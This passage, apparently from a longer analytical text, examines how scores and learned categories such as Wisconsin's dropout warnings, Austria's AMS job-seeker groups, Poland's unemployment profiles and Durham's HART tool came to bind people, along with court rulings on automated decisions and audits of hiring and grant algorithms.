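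The label added no information to the score, so somebody must have responded to the word itself. The study can't show whether the student, her parents or a teacher began to see her differently. The effect was stronger among students without college plans, which fits the idea that labels matter most to people who are unsure of themselves. Labels at the extremes also had larger effects than those in the middle.

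The researchers chose urban, low-income students because they had previously found that failing an exit exam made these students less likely to graduate, but did not affect wealthier or suburban students. The choice was sensible, but it means the five-point figure is not an estimate for students in general.

*The Effect of Test Score Performance Labels on Post-Secondary Educational Outcomes* (Brownstein, 2023) found no evidence that the labels had a large effect in Michigan. The study covered 716,694 students who took the state's eleventh-grade tests between 2008 and 2014. It examined the highest and lowest cut-offs in mathematics and reading, and six outcomes, including whether students ever enrolled in college and whether they earned a degree. Some estimates were statistically significant, but almost all of them lost significance when Brownstein changed the range of scores around the cut-off.

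Four cut-offs and six outcomes make 24 comparisons. Even if labels have no effect, about one should look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Brownstein also made further comparisons for particular groups of students. He was right to give the exceptions little weight.

The two studies could both be right. Michigan students received their labels a year later in their schooling, when many may already have settled their plans, and most of those near the top cut-off in mathematics were not poor. A real effect on unsure, low-income students in cities could be hard to detect in data from a whole state. But Brownstein had a large sample, and his results make it hard to believe that a label on a score report commonly changes whether people go to college.

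Brownstein also reviews studies of other outcomes, where the effects of labels vary in direction as well as size. In Massachusetts, an "Advanced" label made Black and Hispanic students 2.5 percentage points more likely to take an advanced calculus course. In Denmark, third-graders who just missed a better mathematics label did slightly better in sixth grade than those who just got it, by 6% of a standard deviation. The Danish reports gave parents the label without the underlying score. Perhaps some parents who read "below average" responded by helping with homework, which improved their children's later results.

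### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System labelled students using a model learned from data, whereas schools assign test labels according to marks. From 2012, the state's education department used the system to predict whether each middle-school student would finish high school on time. The model drew on more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, race and family income. Staff saw a coloured label beside each student's name: green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high.

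Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated nearly a decade of predictions about which students were at risk of not graduating. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original theory of performative prediction, and this was a real system in which acting on a prediction was supposed to make it false. A student labelled "high risk" should get help and so become more likely to graduate. The paper calls this a "self-negating prophecy".

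The model gave each student a score, the estimated chance of graduating on time, with a margin of error that was nearly always about 3 points. Students were high risk if their score plus the margin fell below 78.5, low risk if their score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate risk otherwise. With a margin of 3 points, a student with a score of 75 was high risk, one with 76 was moderate, and one with 82 was low. The department had picked 78.5 to get a suitable number of students into each group. About 11% were high risk and 6% moderate.

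The labels sorted students well. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. But the scores were misleading. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar students had graduated on time. In fact, around 80% of non-white students with scores of about 60 graduated on time, as did around 80% of white students with scores of about 35.

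Scores can be too pessimistic because warnings worked, but that can't be the main explanation here, since the gaps are much larger than any plausible effect of the labels. Because of the difference between white and non-white students, a school that helped students in order of their scores would have put white students ahead of non-white students who were just as likely to drop out.

### Did the red label help?

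Perdomo and colleagues compared students on either side of the cut-offs. Being labelled high risk instead of moderate raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 11.6. Being labelled moderate instead of low raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The comparison included only districts that logged in to the system at least once a year, so the effect remained uncertain even among districts that used it.

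The intervals are wide because only 1,888 of the about 215,000 students in the full data were close enough to the high-risk cut-off to be included in the estimate. A gain of 4.8 points would be valuable if it were real. It is roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation rate and one at the 85th.

The Markup (2023), a news site that investigated the system, reported that the label "may not have helped students at all", which is a fair summary. Its *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* overstated the findings by saying that the research had found no effect, since the data are about as consistent with a useful gain as with no gain.

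The comparison also cannot measure the effect of having a warning system at all, since every student in it had a label. Perdomo and colleagues cite two randomised trials of other early warning systems that come closer to doing so. In one, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states adopted a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others but did no better on other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grades. The other trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Neither trial followed students long enough to show whether more of them graduated.

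### Schools instead of students

The state may not have needed individual predictions to find students who needed help. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending and average test scores. They took the 11% of students with the worst scores from each model. The graduation rate was 61% in the first model's group and 68% in the second's.

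Suppose tutoring adds five percentage points to the chance of graduating for anyone who is not already almost certain to graduate. Among 1,000 students chosen individually, the number of graduates would rise from 610 to 660. Among 1,000 chosen by school, it would rise from 680 to 730. Tutoring produces 50 more graduates either way, so using the more accurate predictions does not increase its benefit.

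This depends on tutoring working equally well for both groups. Perdomo and colleagues think it might even work better for the group chosen by school, who had better attendance and test scores and so were closer to graduating. Someone who would put the students in most trouble first, whatever the effect on the total, could still prefer individual scores. School-level targeting also misses struggling students in good schools, although those schools have fewer of them and more staff to help.

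Segregation in Wisconsin explains much of the result. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts, and over two thirds of the students at those five schools were Black or Hispanic. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming that the result would hold in New York City.

Wisconsin had considered something like school-level targeting before it built the model. According to The Markup, the education department asked in 2011 for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts, but the governor cut the money from the budget. The department began testing the warning system the next year. Mia Townsend, who had attended schools on the north side of Milwaukee, similarly suggested in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) that the state could use its predictions to improve the schools in "higher-risk" areas instead of labeling children.

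### What staff did with the labels

The department advised schools to look at high-risk students first, but let them decide what to do. Staff got little training. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" one superintendent told The Markup. The official guide did not mention that the model used race and family income. Another superintendent, whose staff had been excited to discover the predictions, changed her mind after reading The Markup's findings.

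The red label was also easy to misread. The Markup reported that nearly three quarters of the students who the system predicted would not graduate on time did graduate. This can happen even if the model works as intended, because the system's rule classes a student with a 70% chance of graduating as high risk. Such a student will probably graduate, but a teacher who sees a red mark beside the student's name is unlikely to read it that way.

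In Racine, middle schools once used the predictions to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. The schools were using a prediction about graduation as a reason to treat a child as a discipline problem. Elsewhere the same label might have led to tutoring. The cut-off study averages over these responses, so an effect near zero could mean that schools did nothing, or that some helped and others did harm. Perdomo and colleagues checked whether the effect differed between groups of students, but they had no record of what each school did with the label.

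It is also unclear how many schools acted on the predictions. According to login records, about two thirds of districts looked at them each year, but only 38% of the 80 districts that answered The Markup's informal survey said they used them.

Students told The Markup that the high-risk label was stigmatising and discouraging, but they were surprised to learn that the system existed. Their reactions show how the label feels to someone who has just heard about it, not that it had discouraged them at school. Any effect on students who had never heard of the label must have come through adults who had, so Hacking's looping effect would have had little chance to occur.

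Feedback through retraining would also have been slow. The department trained a new model each year, but could use only data from students who had reached graduation age. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on data from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The system had already issued predictions for three of those five cohorts, so any influence it had was only beginning to enter the data.

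### Labels outside the study

Hardly any of these studies tested the effect of being assigned to a cluster. Genetic results and exam grades have definitions written in advance, and Wisconsin's bands were ranges of a score. The adverts came closest, since real advertisers group customers by behavior, but the experimenters made up the restaurant and its reason for targeting the students. A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could show some doctors a diabetes patient's subtype and measurements, show others only the measurements, and compare the treatments they chose.

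Limited follow-up is a more serious gap. The experiments mostly measured people within minutes or weeks. The school studies covered years, but each compared students within one state's system and did not follow the label between institutions. If a label adds a small disadvantage at school, and a college and an employer each add another because they rely on it, none of these designs would measure the total. They also would not show it if the label faded after the first year.

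Wisconsin could have provided some evidence on this. In October 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused the warning system and removed its predictions from the districts' dashboard, saying it wanted to explore tools that better met the needs of staff and students. By the test for binding categories, the high-risk label seems to have lacked persistence, since the department could withdraw it with a letter. However, districts had been able to download all their students' scores in a single visit, so a counsellor may still have a spreadsheet with the old score of a student who was labeled high risk in eighth grade in autumn 2022 and was due to graduate in 2027.

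## Deployed systems and court rulings

The AMS, Austria's public employment service, deleted its whole scoring system in autumn 2020 after four years of work, so its caseworkers, unlike school staff in Wisconsin, should have no old scores left to look up. The AMS then spent five more years in court over the system. The dispute left an unusually full public record of how an institution uses a regression to sort people into three groups. It also tested when European law treats a score as a decision.

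### How the AMS calculated a job seeker's chances

In its judgment, Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), lists the ten pieces of information the model used: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, earlier career, the regional labour market and the length of the current spell with the AMS. The model left out motivation, addiction, debts and housing.

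The developers, Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, published one of the equations. It estimates a person's chance of at least 90 days' unsubsidised work in the next seven months. The method is logistic regression, which adds up points for a person's characteristics and converts the total into a probability:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

An Austrian man under 30 scores 0.10 points if he has only compulsory schooling, has worked steadily in services, has not been unemployed in the past four years and lives in a favourable region. That gives him a 52% chance. Suppose the 53-year-old woman in Vienna matches him in everything except age, sex and health. She loses 0.70 points for being 50 or over, 0.14 for being a woman and 0.67 for her back trouble. Her total is −1.41, which gives her a 20% chance. Without the back trouble, her chance would be 32%.

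If she had registered as unemployed in at least three of the past four years, but never for as long as 180 days, she would gain 1.98 points and her chance would rise to 64%. This is probably because seasonal workers lose their jobs every year and get them back. An official defining "poor prospects" by hand would be unlikely to think of rewarding repeated unemployment.

The model built for the AMS, Austria's public employment service, subtracted 0.15 points for care duties, but only from women's scores. According to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, the head of the AMS defended this by saying that care duties had little observed effect on men's job prospects. The AMS said the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. This is reasonable for a forecast, since leaving out a disadvantage would not make employers stop discriminating. But the AMS was also going to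 use the forecast to decide who got help. Losing points could move a woman from the high group to the middle one, where she would get more support, or from the middle group to the low one, where she would get less.

The model gave everyone with the same combination of characteristics the same estimated chance of finding work. The developers counted 81,000 possible combinations and suggested that the share of people in each who had found work could improve the forecasts. The AMS handles about 1.2 million cases a year, so even if all were suitable for this version of the model, the average combination would contain about 15, too few for a reliable percentage. The AMS used separate models for young people, recent immigrants and people with gaps in their records, because it knew less about their past.

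The system used different measures of employment for its high and low groups. A job seeker was in the high group if her chance of 90 days' work in seven months was above 66%, and in the low group if her chance of 180 days' work in two years was below 25%. The developers estimated separate models for later points in a spell of unemployment, every three months for two years and then at 30, 36 and 48 months, so a person could change group by remaining out of work.

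### What advisers could do with the score

The AMS expected people in the high group to need little beyond quick job placement. The low group's exclusion from costlier help was narrower than the public debate sometimes implied. PPC Land, a trade news site that reported on the later court case, says people in the low group could still get 90–95% of the support measures, but not expensive specialised training. That percentage doesn't show how much money they would have lost, since the excluded measures were among the most expensive.

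Training slides from the AMS (2020) stated that advisers made the decisions, but listed exceptions. Fixed rules for young people and for anyone with a job offer took precedence over the adviser's decision, and a "perspectives check" could produce a different result from the adviser's.

Unlike Wisconsin's students, AMS clients would at least have known about the score. In an AMS script for advisers, a client asks whether she can see her chances, and the answer is "yes, of course". If a client disagreed with the adviser's assessment, the adviser had to record the disagreement in her support agreement.

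### The ban of August 2020

The AMS began piloting the system at the end of 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for advisers on 1 January 2021. On 16 August 2020, the data protection authority prohibited the system from that date unless a suitable legal basis existed by then.

The authority had two main objections. It argued that the calculation produced new information about a person, an "informational added value", which a public body needed explicit legal permission to create. It also argued that the system made automated decisions, which Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts. The guidelines that left the final decision to advisers were internal, and the authority could not rule out that some advisers would simply adopt the score.

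The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. It saw no added value in the score, because an adviser assessing a client weighs the same facts and also reaches a conclusion. That is a fair point about a single interview. But unlike an adviser's impression, the score is a percentage that every office in the country can compare with a cut-off, which is partly why the AMS wanted the system.

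The court held that Article 22, on automated decisions, applied only to decisions made without any human intervention. The authority had warned that advisers with less time for each client would routinely adopt the score. The court replied that this concerned possible misuse of the system, not whether the system was lawful. The authority appealed to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which waited for the EU's Court of Justice to decide a case about German credit scores.

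### SCHUFA and the meaning of a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the score to banks. It does not grant or refuse loans. A German court asked whether calculating the score could still count as an automated decision.

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a bank draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. Article 22 applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The court interpreted "decision" broadly. In the German case before it, the bank almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low.

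The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, an applicant could not use Article 22 against SCHUFA or demand that it explain how it had calculated her score. The bank would have to answer her instead, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not anyone complains. It makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A person subject to a decision under the contract or consent exception can ask for human intervention, give her own view and contest the result.

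Two weeks later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied this reasoning to the AMS. It rejected the objection about added value, finding that employment law described the service's task and the data it could use clearly enough. But it also held that the advisers' final say did not settle whether the process was automated, since the German bank had also had the final say. Guidelines and training might show that advisers did not rely on the score alone, but did not rule out that the score was decisive.

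The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that the score would be an automated decision if it largely determined a person's group. It sent the case back because the lower court had never established how advisers used the score. *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, by Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, describes the judgment less cautiously, as a finding that the score was an automated decision.

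### The ruling of September 2025

The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again on 1 September 2025. PPC Land reports that the court found the advisers' role substantive. An adviser always interviewed the client first, and was "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the score when her own assessment differed. The software could not overwrite her correction. She could read an explanation of the classification and ask a colleague to check whether it was plausible. Managers tracked corrections so they could step in if an adviser accepted every score.

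These are better safeguards than most systems have. But in PPC Land's account, the court's reasoning relies on rules, training and controls, and the court found "no indications" that advisers used the score as the decisive factor despite these safeguards. An override rate from the pilot would have been more direct evidence of how advisers used the score, though it can be hard to interpret. If advisers changed 2% of the scores, they might have been deferring to the model, or the model might have been right about the rest.

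Other Austrian scores have failed the same legal test. On 25 September 2025, the data protection authority ruled against KSV1870, a credit agency whose risk score had led an energy supplier to reject a customer automatically, without an interview. PPC Land reports that the authority treated calculating and transmitting the score as a prohibited decision.

The AMS gained little from its court victory. *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*, from The International, reports that the ban had covered storing and processing the data as well as using the system, so in autumn 2020 the AMS had to delete nearly everything, at a cost of about €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project and that one would probably use AI today instead of regression. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025)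 describes the ruling as supporting the tool's "continued use", although the tool had been unusable since the 2020 deletion.

### How well the legal test detects a binding category

The test in SCHUFA closely matches two of the four conditions for a binding category, consequences and reliance. Article 22 requires a significant effect on the person, and the Court of Justice asks how strongly someone else relies on the score, whatever its maker calls it. The Austrian judges extended this question to reliance by advisers who worked for the institution that used the model.

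The law applies to each use of a score separately, however, and a category can become binding through many weak uses as well as through one strong use. Suppose a woman's landlord, insurer, phone company and bank each give a little weight to her risk band. None of them draws on the score strongly enough to turn it into a decision, but the same band affects her dealings with all four.

The law lets people leave a category mainly as a remedy. They can contest an automated decision when Article 22 applies and an exception permits the decision. If a court finds that staff have real discretion, Article 22 and its specific rights do not apply. The AMS had its own complaints procedure, but another office with attentive advisers might not. Even a successful challenge usually changes only one person's category. The Viennese job seeker might persuade her adviser to move her to the middle group, but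 the 25% cut-off would stay the same.

The test does not cover persistence. The Court of Justice does expect suitable statistical methods and error correction as safeguards, and these could expose a bad model. But nobody in the Austrian case had to decide whether moving money away from the low group made sense, and Eppel and colleagues later found little support for it. A law can also authorise a category, which makes it lawful and harder to remove.

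Article 22 also doesn't cover categories that people apply by hand. South Africa's race tribunals examined people individually, yet it is hard to think of a more binding classification. Human involvement affects whether a decision counts as automated under European law, but it makes a category less binding only if the people involved are willing and able to depart from it.

One clear advantage of the legal test is that regulators can apply it before a system is fully in use. Persistence becomes visible only after years, so an authority that waited for all four conditions would usually act too late.

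### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Staff at Poland's job centres had the final say over how unemployed people were classified, but they hardly ever overrode the program. From 2014 the centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort people into three profiles. The program awarded points for facts such as age, disability and length of unemployment, and for answers given in an interview. Officials had chosen the questions and the points, so the profiles were not learned categories, but they worked much like the Austrian groups.

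People with the first profile were thought to need little more than help finding vacancies. Those with the second had access to most of what the job centre offered. People with the third were rated furthest from work on the basis of the questionnaire, and they qualified for a short list of measures, such as special programmes and referral to outside contractors. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that investigated the system, reported that some people with the third profile received practically no help.

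Staff could change a profile, but according to Panoptykon they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. They had little time, some feared having to justify a change to superiors, and some believed the computer was more objective than they were. Unemployed people had no right to appeal their profile.

Such a low override rate is strong evidence that staff relied on the result, but it probably doesn't capture all of their discretion. A clerk who wanted a client to have the second profile could phrase a question helpfully or record a doubtful answer generously before the program added up the points, and the records would show no override. Clients could also learn which answers led to more help. An auditor would need to compare the interviews with the recorded answers to find out how often this happened.

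Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in June 2018 that parliament, not a minister, had to specify which personal data the job centres could collect for profiling. In response, the government abolished the profiles in 2019. The Austrian authority made a similar argument about legal permission, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof rejected it.

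For five years, the Polish profiles had serious consequences and were almost impossible to leave, yet they disappeared soon after losing their legal basis. This may be partly because few other institutions relied on them, and partly because many job centres had not found them useful, so there was nobody to defend them.

### A marketing category in a police station

The police force in Durham, in north-east England, used a commercial classification of neighbourhoods as part of its assessment of individuals. The credit agency Experian sells the classification, called Mosaic, which sorts British households and postcodes into several dozen types using a large collection of public and commercial data. Each type has a name, such as "Disconnected Youth" or "Asian Heritage", and a short description of how such people live. Companies use the types to decide where to send advertising.

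Durham police worked with researchers at the University of Cambridge on the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART. It predicted whether somebody in custody would commit another offence in the next two years, and placed the person in a low, moderate or high risk band. Custody officers used the bands to help decide who could join Checkpoint, a programme meant for the moderate band that offered support instead of prosecution. Most of HART's 34 inputs described the person's age and criminal record, but one was the Mosaic type of their address.

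Experian had not designed Mosaic to predict crime, so HART's use of it is "off-label" in Fourcade and Healy's sense. It also shows how a category's origins can become hidden when another system uses it. A marketing manager can look up what "Disconnected Youth" means and decide that it sounds silly. In HART, the type was one value among many in a model of hundreds of decision trees, and a custody officer saw only the final band.

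The campaign group Big Brother Watch drew public attention to the arrangement in 2018, and after heavy criticism Durham removed Mosaic from the model. Nobody outside the project can say how many people's bands the Mosaic type had changed, but it may have been very few, because the model had 33 other inputs. Removing it may have changed little for the same reason, and also because a model that still has part of a person's postcode can recover some of the information in the neighbourhood type.

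Police work of this kind falls under separate data protection rules rather than the GDPR. Even if the GDPR had applied, the SCHUFA test would probably not have covered Mosaic, because no officer drew strongly on the neighbourhood type. It contributed to another score, and the person making the decision saw only that score. Durham was able to withdraw from the arrangement on its own and did so, but Experian continued to sell Mosaic to its other customers.

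### Four kinds of online learner

Mosaic left some trace in a real decision, though nobody measured its effect. In *The social life of Learning Analytics*, Perrotta and Williamson (2016) make a broader claim about education, based only on documents. They call cluster analysis a "performative device", meaning that it helps create the kinds of learner it appears to discover.

In the main example, Stanford University researchers studied three of the university's online courses and found four clusters of students: completing, auditing, disengaging and sampling. They justified the clusters partly by saying that they made educational sense. Another team tried the same approach on FutureLearn, a British platform with more emphasis on discussion. The team again found completing and sampling students, along with five other groups, including "strong starters" and "keen completers". It concluded that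 clusters from one kind of course could not simply be carried over to another.

The comparison partly supports Perrotta and Williamson. A course's requirements affect which clusters appear, and researchers who treat the clusters as universal types of learner forget this. Perrotta and Williamson are less persuasive when they suggest that clustering is safer in biology, where they think features are more clearly separate. The sepsis phenotypes were based on routine medical measurements and replicated poorly.

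The claim about creating learners needs different evidence. A student classed as "disengaging" would have to receive different messages, easier material or less attention from a tutor, and then behave differently as a result. Perrotta and Williamson quote warnings that predictions could narrow students' opportunities, but they do not follow any students. They show how researchers might come to believe in a cluster, which is an early step towards hardening, but not that being placed in one affected any student.

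### Adults who have to prove their age

Some platforms now use a model to decide whether a user is a child, and apply the result until the user proves it wrong. OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The model uses signals such as the account's age, when it is usually active, how the person uses it and the age she has stated. If it predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT restricts some kinds of content, including sexual and violent role play. An adult misclassified as a minor can restore full access by confirming her age, for instance with a selfie checked by an outside company.

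Laws and parents distinguished minors from adults long before age-prediction models existed, and a birth certificate settles which of the two a person is. The model only learns to recognise who belongs to each category. Age prediction is therefore a case of assignment, like placing someone in a risk band, and its errors are much easier to define than errors in assigning a diabetes subtype.

Age prediction can shift the burden of proving age onto the user. A website that asks for a date of birth accepts the user's word, but a platform that predicts age can give more weight to the user's behaviour. On a hypothetical platform with 1,000,000 adult users and 100,000 minors, a model that flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults would flag 90,000 minors and 50,000 adults. More than a third of the people it treated as children would be adults. Even a fairly accurate model can therefore misclassify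 many people when most users are adults.

There are good reasons to accept some of these mistakes. Showing a 13-year-old material meant for adults may do more harm than asking a 40-year-old for a selfie, and a platform that demanded documents from everybody would collect far more sensitive data. Users can also correct a wrong classification more easily than people could under the Polish system. But the burden of doing so is greatest for people who don't want to send a company a photo of their face or who have no suitable documents. Others may never bother because the restrictions seldom affect them, and they will go on being treated as minors.

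Those users could also distort the next model if a platform trained it on each account's current status. Adults who had never objected would count as confirmed minors, and the model would learn to classify similar adults as minors. Training only on users with verified ages would avoid this error, though people who agree to verification may differ from those who don't. If other companies accepted a platform's age status as proof, a user might have to correct a mistake in several places.

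### Which systems leave records

The Austrian system is well documented because people challenged it. The developers published an equation, the digital rights group epicenter.works put the training slides online, and judges described the rules in detail. Panoptykon and Big Brother Watch did similar work in Poland and Britain. When nobody complains about a customer segment that an insurer uses, no court rules on it, and the people in the segment may never learn enough to complain.

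The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often learned categories become entrenched. They overrepresent systems that people could identify and challenge, which are probably the most likely to be stopped. Austria never used its groups to decide support nationwide, Durham dropped Mosaic, and Poland abolished its profiles. These outcomes don't show that such categories are usually easy to remove, because the most firmly established ones may be those that nobody has thought of taking to court.

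Austria had planned to collect some of the missing evidence. In its leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), BMASGK, the ministry responsible for employment, promised that a recognised research institute would observe how offices used the system and report regularly. Several years of reports could have shown whether advisers corrected the score less often as they grew used to it, and whether people in the low group found less work than similar people had before. The ban may have protected those job seekers from a bad policy, but it also means nobody will find out how the policy would have affected them.

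## What an audit could catch

Austria's promised monitoring would have tracked job seekers for years after the model classified them. The audits that laws now require are narrower and mostly check whether a system's predictions are accurate and whether its results differ by sex, race or another legally protected characteristic. A learned category can pass both checks and still become a binding social fact.

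### What audits check now

New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law, Local Law 144, as a first in the United States. It covers programs that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the program every year, and must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants what the program assesses, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains.

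The auditor calculates the rate at which the program selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and compares each rate with the highest one. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. American employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a first sign of discrimination. This threshold is crude because it ignores how many percentage points separate the groups. Fred Oswald of Rice University pointed out that rates of 1.5% and 2% fall below it, in a public comment on the draft rules in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022). Rates of 76% and 95% pass, despite a 19-point difference.

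In another comment, Liz O'Sullivan, whose company Parity audits such programs, warned that pooled figures can hide discrimination. Suppose a program considers 900 women and 100 men for nursing jobs and selects half of each group. For engineering jobs it considers 100 women and 900 men, and selects 20% of the women and half of the men. Across both kinds of job it selects 47% of women and 50% of men, a ratio of 0.94. In engineering alone the ratio is 0.4. O'Sullivan also noted that a program that doesn't work can look fair, because it approves or rejects every group at the same rate.

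The city has not enforced the law well. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found one problem in 32 published audits, according to DLA Piper, while the state Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. Enforcement may now become stricter. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech that autumn. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their hiring tools, since the department had more money and staff and a commissioner interested in algorithmic decisions. But stricter enforcement would only make the same kind of audit more careful.

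The European Union's AI Act goes further by setting duties for the makers of high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. They will have to manage risks, check their data, reach a suitable level of accuracy and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Jordan Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a new regulation has moved the date to 2 December 2027 without changing the duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year when the whole Act takes effect. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. So at the end of 2026, a European benefits office that sorts claimants into risk bands must obey data protection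 law, including the SCHUFA ruling, but not yet the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

### Groups with no standing in law

Neither kind of audit includes "low engagers" as a category. Anti-discrimination law starts from named classes, and boyd's example of what it can miss is software that allocates shifts. An employer can set it up so that few workers get enough hours to qualify for benefits and the same people seldom work together, which gives them little chance to form a union. The workers who lose out may have nothing else in common, so the employer has not discriminated against them in the legal sense. Researchers who look for discrimination in algorithms usually start by checking whether a cluster matches a known category such as race, which is a good way to find a disguised version of an old category but will miss a new one.

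Wachter (2022) concludes in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* that existing law mostly could not protect the groups that algorithms create. Some of these groups have ordinary names, such as dog owners, video gamers or sad teenagers. Others are based on mouse movements or the pixels of a picture, and nobody has a word for them. The European Court of Justice has long resisted adding to the list of protected grounds. A claimant also usually has to point to a comparable group that was treated better, which is difficult if she can't tell what group she is in. Wachter mentions Dutch insurers that charged more for flats with certain number and letter combinations, such as 4A. The people who live in these flats have no history of oppression and aren't looked down on.

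Wachter argues that the law should also protect people in groups created by algorithms, because their position resembles that of people judged by traits they were born with. She calls this "artificial immutability". People can't change a characteristic if they don't know that it counts, or if they know only that "online behaviour" counts but not which behaviour is good. They can't plan around a rule that changes with each retraining, or control their eye movements in a video interview. And if the group matches no concept that people have, they can't act on even a full explanation. Good criteria for decisions would be stable, transparent, connected to the decision, and ethically acceptable.

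The idea explains how a category can be almost impossible to leave even when no rule keeps anyone in it. It is also broad enough to cover an intensive care patient's blood results, which she cannot control but nobody wants doctors to ignore. Wachter accepts this and leaves justification to be judged in each context. But her claim that AI makes the four criteria practically impossible to meet seems too strong. The Austrian developers published an equation with fixed weights, so a job seeker could have looked up exactly how much being over 50 lowered her score. She could not have changed her age, but age is immutable in the traditional sense, with or without AI.

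### The Dutch student grants

A Dutch case shows how much an audit can depend on linking a new group to an old one. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, checked whether students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home really did. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how DUO chose whom to check. A simple rule gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents scored higher. Staff used risk bands based on these scores to decide whom to investigate, and a score of 60 or more counted as high risk.

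The rule did not mention ethnicity, and no model had learned the rule from data. But students with a family background outside Europe were more likely to be in vocational education and to live close to their parents, so the rule put them at a disadvantage. It scored over 350,000 students over more than ten years before anyone established this. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

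DUO had no record of its students' origins, and European data protection law restricts collecting such data, so the first audit relied on totals from the national statistics office. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom worked with the non-profit Algorithm Audit, wanted to know whether an auditor without those totals could have found the problem by clustering.

Their program begins with all students in one cluster. It finds the cluster in which the outcome of interest (in this case, whether the rule labeled a student high risk) varies most, splits it into two groups of similar students, and repeats this until the clusters would become too small. A program that searches for differences will find some by chance, so the researchers built the clusters from 80% of the students and tested the differences on the other 20%. They also required stronger evidence when testing several clusters at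 once.

Applied to 214,599 students from 2014, the program produced three clusters:

| Cluster | Share of students | Called high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from home | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational, close to home | 16% | 50% | 41% |

The program was always likely to recover the rule's own logic, because it clustered students by education, age and distance, the only facts the rule used. The figures in the last column came from the statistics office. Clustering helped the auditor identify which groups to examine, but a person still had to examine them. Holstege and colleagues say that the tool can only start an inquiry. They measured who got the high-risk label rather than who deserved it, because DUO had checked the living arrangements of only 3,179 students.

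An audit for hardening has to be able to investigate a cluster even when its members have no claim of ethnic discrimination. Suppose the third cluster had contained the same share of students from migrant families as the other two. Its members would still have had a 50% chance of the high-risk label, and the agency would have had just as little justification for its rule. But they would have had no discrimination claim and probably no compensation.

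### Eight tests for a learned category

No law seems to require this kind of audit, though most of its parts already exist somewhere. The last column of the table shows which step in the hardening sequence each test could detect.

| Test | Question | Data | Statistic | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of choices | Who chose the variables, the number of groups and the names? | Contracts, emails, discarded analyses | Share of choices with a named person and a reason | Choose variables, group, name |
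| Regrouping | Does a new analysis find the same groups? | Fresh cases, same measurements | Adjusted Rand index | Group |
| Boundary comparison | Does the label affect borderline cases? | Outcomes just inside and just outside the group | Jump at the boundary | Attach consequences |
| Unlabelled sample | How would members do without the label? | Outcomes of a random sample whose label staff cannot see | Difference from labelled members | Adapt |
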